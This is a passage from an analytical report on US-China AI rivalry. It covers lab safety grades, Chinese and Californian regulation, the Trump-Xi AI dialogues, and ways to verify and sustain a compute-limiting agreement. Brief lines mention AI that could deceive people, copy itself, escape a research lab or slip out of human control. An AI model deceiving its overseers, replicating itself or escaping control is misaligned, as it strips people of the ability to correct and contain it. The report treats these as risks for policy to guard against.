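The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large, so whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one depends a lot on which companies one compares. Zhipu or Alibaba scored better than xAI, but no Chinese company scored close to the top three.

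The index favours companies that publish a lot. An F for risk assessment can mean a company runs no serious tests or that it keeps them private, and the institute admits it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The institute tried to limit the bias by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, which relies less on public documents.

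The grades for current harms offer a partial check because they draw on tests of the models themselves. Zhipu and Alibaba got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But these grades also reflect lawsuits, incidents and military work, which lowered some American companies' grades, and they are a poor measure of catastrophic risk. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, every Chinese company failed and the best American companies got only a D+.

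American companies have also weakened their earlier pledges to pause, for which the index criticises OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The strongest evidence that the leading American companies are more careful than Chinese ones is therefore their testing and research on dangerous abilities, rather than their promises.

### What Chinese regulation covers

One reviewer described Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the risks of very advanced AI. Their caution then depends heavily on what the government requires, and most of the binding rules are not about those risks.

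Since August 2023, companies have had to assess their model's security and register with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China if the service could influence public opinion. A technical document from February 2024 sets out the tests and lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy. Companies need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of those that testers ask.

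FAR.AI's results for V4 Pro show that a model can pass a strict test of direct questions and still be easy to misuse. The document tells companies to pay attention to AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons, but sets no pass mark for any of these.

Registration also comes too late to prevent some of the worst dangers. The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in mainland China. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents in 2026 happened during training and testing, so a similar accident at a Chinese company could happen before the company had to register anything.

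The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 with the regulator's guidance, warns that people could lose control of AI and that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends that people keep control over important decisions. The framework shows that Chinese officials are considering these dangers, but companies aren't legally required to follow it. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 also call for better monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms.

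The rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026 are binding, but they deal with emotional dependence and the protection of vulnerable users. Under the December 2025 draft, companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. Although such rules could save lives, they do nothing to stop a research model from escaping or a terrorist from downloading weights.

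China's government can act without a specific law, and it could probably stop a training run as informally as it held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. That could make China quicker than the United States to halt a project that officials considered dangerous. The speed would help only if officials knew about the danger in time and cared more about it than about falling behind.

### How American rules compare

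American law places fewer requirements on ordinary chatbots than Chinese law does, but more on how developers handle catastrophic risks. The main duties in California's law, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish how they manage the risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, including through weapons or loss of control. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the Chinese registration rules do not cover.

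The law mostly requires disclosure. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. The law may also not apply to many Chinese developers, even if they offer their models in California. For example, Qwen3-Max fell well below the law's compute threshold, though a model below the threshold can still be dangerous. New York and Illinois have also passed laws.

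The federal government has done more through its other powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. Chinese companies published the weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that summer. Those models were less capable, but the contrast suggests that the US government was more willing than China's to delay a release over the risk of hacking.

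Washington's interventions were temporary and applied to model releases, so the companies could keep training. Neither Chinese nor American law sets a capability level at which a developer has to stop.

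## Whether Washington and Beijing can restrain each other

A limit on AI development that covered both American and Chinese companies would need an agreement between their governments. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted any limit on how fast its companies could develop AI.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

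American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but announced no agreement. Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry described them as the first AI dialogue held under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The next day, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,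 noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

A channel like this could help prevent a war that starts by mistake. If a swarm of agents like OpenAI's broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could ease tensions. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

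In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its rule on rented chips. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

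The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but the report does not mention military decisions. China's official summary also promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own summary when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

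| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | A channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI (Bessent, in an interview) | AI stays under human control, and the two countries cooperate more on its risks |

The two accounts of the Shenzhen talks are compatible, but only the American one includes an understanding that could restrict a military. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

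Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Without such a definition, a person who approves every target after a two-second look still counts as "involved". Liao also said that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to limit the time humans spend on each decision.

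None of these understandings is a treaty. They set no limit on chips, training or models and no penalty for breaking a promise.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda. The leaders will have to divide their attention between AI, tariffs and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. China's Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures against the chip rule.

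### What each government says about slowing down

Trump opposes slowing AI development. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, VOA reports. Bessent sees no conflict between the military understanding and the competition. He told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead.

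China's position is less clear. Two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Both objected to holding China back, which Amodei had proposed alongside a slowdown. Neither statement rules out a limit that applies equally to both countries, but Beijing hasn't proposed one.

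Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex attacks, which seriously threatened China's infrastructure. A limit on American models would reduce that threat, so China might want one. But Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also kept China from getting frontier compute.

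Smaller agreements avoid that problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that both countries would gain from sharing safety tests and safeguards, and that the next advance in testing might come from China. Neither side would lose much of its position in the race. Such sharing fits what Bessent said he expected from the dialogue, though it would not give either side more time.

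American voters may be more willing to slow down than their president. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans wanted no one to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Holding that view does not imply support for a treaty with China that would allow inspectors into American data centres.

### Something to count

IFP points out that "pacing" could mean many different policies. Governments can check compliance only with limits on things they can measure, such as the number of chips, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, or the size of data centres.

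A limit on the number of chips is easier to check than a limit on training runs, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, while a training run leaves no trace that an outsider can see. But a chip limit gets weaker as each chip gets faster, and it also restricts harmless uses. A limit on training runs targets the danger more directly and need not affect the computing that hospitals and online shops use.

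Better training methods would also weaken a limit on training compute. Suppose two governments ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year, the low end of the estimates for catching up, then two years later developers could match the smallest banned model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep banning models that capable, or by 94% if the compute needed fell 16-fold a year.

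*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on a personal blog, proposes the simplest measure, a cap on the gigawatts of new data centres each country can build. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs enormous new capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it significantly. Inspectors could check the cap fairly easily. But power is an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more work per watt, and a developer could still move existing chips from serving customers to training.

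The two sides would also have to agree on what is fair. Five American companies own about fourteen times as much compute as all Chinese companies. A freeze would preserve that ratio, and China would probably see it as a trap. Equal additions would instead disadvantage the United States. If the American companies own 70 units and the Chinese 5, and each side adds 20, the ratio falls from 14 to 3.6. On IFP's scale, the lead that compute alone gives the United States would fall from about 12 months to six.

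### Ways of checking

No single method covers everything. The assessments of readiness in this table are approximate.

| Method | How ready it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Governments use both now | What a data centre is computing, and small or hidden sites |
| Counting chips against sales records | Feasible, but no international system exists | Chips already smuggled, and secret production |
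| Checking a chip's location electronically | Workable on some recent chips | Disconnected chips, and what any chip is computing |
| Checking records of training | Mostly research | Anything that runs on undeclared chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible wherever governments allow it | Small, loyal teams |

A location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. This would show that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to China, for example, but not whether its owner was training a banned model.

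In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect hidden large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would then check whether the recorded training could have produced a sample of the snapshots, partly by repeating short stretches of it. If the developer had hidden a large run, some snapshots wouldn't match its record.

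Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If 1% of a site's chips had done banned work, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of *n* chips would be:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of the chips at a site were used for a banned training run, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the site had 50,000 chips or a million. That makes declared sites fairly easy to police. But inspectors can't sample chips at a site they don't know exists, so enforcing a training limit also requires an inventory of chips.

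Inspections would also expose secrets. A training record shows a developer's methods, and weights are what a rival would most like to steal. A sealed computer that reported only whether a site complied would reduce that risk, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it.

Even good inspectors could miss progress that needs little compute. A small team using chips the agreement allows might find a much more efficient training method and save it until the agreement ends. Interviews with researchers might reveal this, though a government could coach the researchers or choose which ones inspectors meet.

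Finally, each side needs a way to respond if the other cheats. It could resume its own development, cut off trade in chips or, at the extreme, sabotage the rival's project. Resuming would take time, especially if the honest side had broken up its research teams and used its chips for something else. To make its threat to resume credible, a government would have to keep those teams and chips ready, which its rival might see as preparation for cheating.

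### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed proposal for a deal between the two countries. The project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told Semafor that the group's members were "not exactly de-growthers" but that people had to avoid the risks of AI if they wanted its benefits. Critics who favour faster development dismiss the fear behind the plan.

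*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan under which each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The system would track 98.5% of chips. Developers could train models only at audited sites and would have to make their research transparent. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade, when models were about as capable as human geniuses, so that researchers could work on alignment. Millions of such systems would go into use afterwards.

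The missing 1.5% might matter. In a country with the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips, it would be 75,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over six months at the speed developers typically get. Grok 4 would be an old model by the 2030s, and a secret project would have about one sixty-sixth of the compute at the monitored sites. On IFP's scale, it would be about 20 months behind. But it could keep working through the pause, so a pause of several years might give it time to catch up and move ahead.

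The technology for checking such a deal without relying on trust would take one or two years to develop, by the plan's estimate. That is longer than the present American lead, so if American developers stopped to wait for it while Chinese developers continued, the lead could be gone before inspections began. The obvious remedy is to build the technology before anyone agrees to stop. IFP doubts how much is known about the dangers of automated AI research, but it still supports some preparation, partly because it fears that a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

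Plan A also assumes that about ten years would pass before someone could build compute that inspectors can't track. A more ambitious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, potentially for decades. It would introduce the restrictions in stages and concedes that nobody will adopt them soon. If Plan A's estimate is right, a ban that lasted decades would continue after inspectors could no longer verify it.

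### How long an agreement could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's model of racing companies, examines whether Plan A or any similar deal could last. It adds a foreign rival, which the first model left out, and finds that a domestic speed limit can then raise global risk. Both countries gain if both hold back, but only while each would still have time to respond if the other secretly moved ahead.

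A simplified example with invented numbers shows why that time could run out. Suppose a cheater now needs *T* months of secret work to gain a decisive lead, and that better chips and methods halve that time every *h* months. The other side needs *D* months to notice and respond. The agreement is safe for:

*h* × log₂(*T* ÷ *D*) months

If *T* is 24 months and *h* and *D* are both 12 months, the agreement is safe for one year. Cutting *D* to six months makes it safe for two years, and cutting *D* to three months makes it safe for three years. Each additional year requires inspectors and governments to act twice as fast. Slowing the growth of compute would extend the safe period more, because doubling *h* doubles its length.

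*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments can all make cooperation last longer. The channel and dialogue that Trump and Xi have set up would help only a little, because a government that is cheating won't use them to report its own violations.

### What nuclear arms control suggests

Rival states can agree to arms control. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as cooperation between potential enemies, and the United States and the Soviet Union later signed several agreements while pointing thousands of warheads at each other.

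The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. It didn't limit warheads, and both sides later put several on a single missile. An AI agreement that counted chips or buildings would have the same weakness, since each country could replace old chips with faster ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed the same year, banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme in violation of it.

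Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, and that companies do most of the research. People also disagree about the danger, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably. Each difference makes a limit harder to agree on or enforce. AI is also a commercial product, unlike a warhead, and American developers have promised investors enormous revenues and would lobby against a cap.

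In an AI treaty, advanced chips would be the closest equivalent to nuclear material, because both are physical, expensive and hard to make. But the same number of chips can produce a better model as methods improve, whereas the explosive potential of uranium doesn't change. An AI treaty would therefore need regular revision, which would be difficult because governments often take years to negotiate a single agreement.

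Hatz also describes Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. By that reasoning, Washington and Beijing could start by exchanging lists of dangerous behaviours to test for, and leave methods that depend on a model's internal workings until later.

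Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that important AI ideas would leak even under very tight security. He meant this as a warning to anyone who hoped to keep a lead long enough to do safety work at the end. But if secrets leak that easily, a large hidden project would also be hard to keep from a rival's spies. This is encouraging for inspectors, because a cheater would run a real risk of discovery.

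Nuclear history also suggests that shocks can make radical agreements thinkable for a while. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as such a period, though the boldest plan of those years, for international control of nuclear technology, failed. The accidents of 2026 persuaded some American companies to support slowing down, but they haven't persuaded either government.

### Whether near-equality helps

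Near-equality between the two countries might help an agreement, as it may have helped the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because countries that can't expect to win have less to lose by stopping. The opposing argument is that when rivals are level, a small violation can put the cheater ahead. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest near parity, and *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that an agreement's time runs out faster when the two countries are more alike.

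Much of this disagreement is about how large a lead one country needs to dominate the other. The table shows how long each country would have to cheat to gain that lead if the other had stopped completely.

| Lead needed to dominate | American lead at the start | United States must cheat for | China must cheat for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 1 month | 1 month |
| 1 month | 7 months | Already dominates | 8 months |
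| 12 months | None | 12 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 5 months | 19 months |

If a one-month lead in AI is decisive, two equally advanced countries can trust each other only if inspectors catch every violation within weeks. If a decisive lead takes a year, equality makes an agreement easier to enforce, because inspectors have 12 months to catch a violation by either side. If the United States started seven months ahead, inspectors would have only five months to catch an American violation, and China would have good reason to demand stricter inspections of American sites than it accepted for its own.

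The present lead of six or seven months hasn't let the United States dominate China, so at today's pace a decisive lead must be longer than that, though how much longer is unknown. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, equal countries can keep an agreement only if no lead shorter than the critical window of AI development is decisive. In Gan's other paper, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months when companies race. If the critical window is about that long, the two countries could keep an agreement only if a year's lead were too short for either to dominate the other, which is a lot to assume.

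Recursive self-improvement would make a short lead more valuable, because a few months could bring years of progress. Near-equality between the two countries is therefore more likely to help an agreement signed before recursive self-improvement begins than one signed afterwards. This is another reason to negotiate early, although the tools for checking compliance are least developed now.

Mutual restraint also requires leaders to believe that their countries are nearly equal. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and an official who thinks so has little reason to trade away an advantage. Beijing may be equally confident that its own chip industry will catch up. If the chip rule and the end of distillation widen the gap to about 16 months, the United States will need less secret progress to reach any given lead, and China will have more to fear from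 a pause it can't verify.
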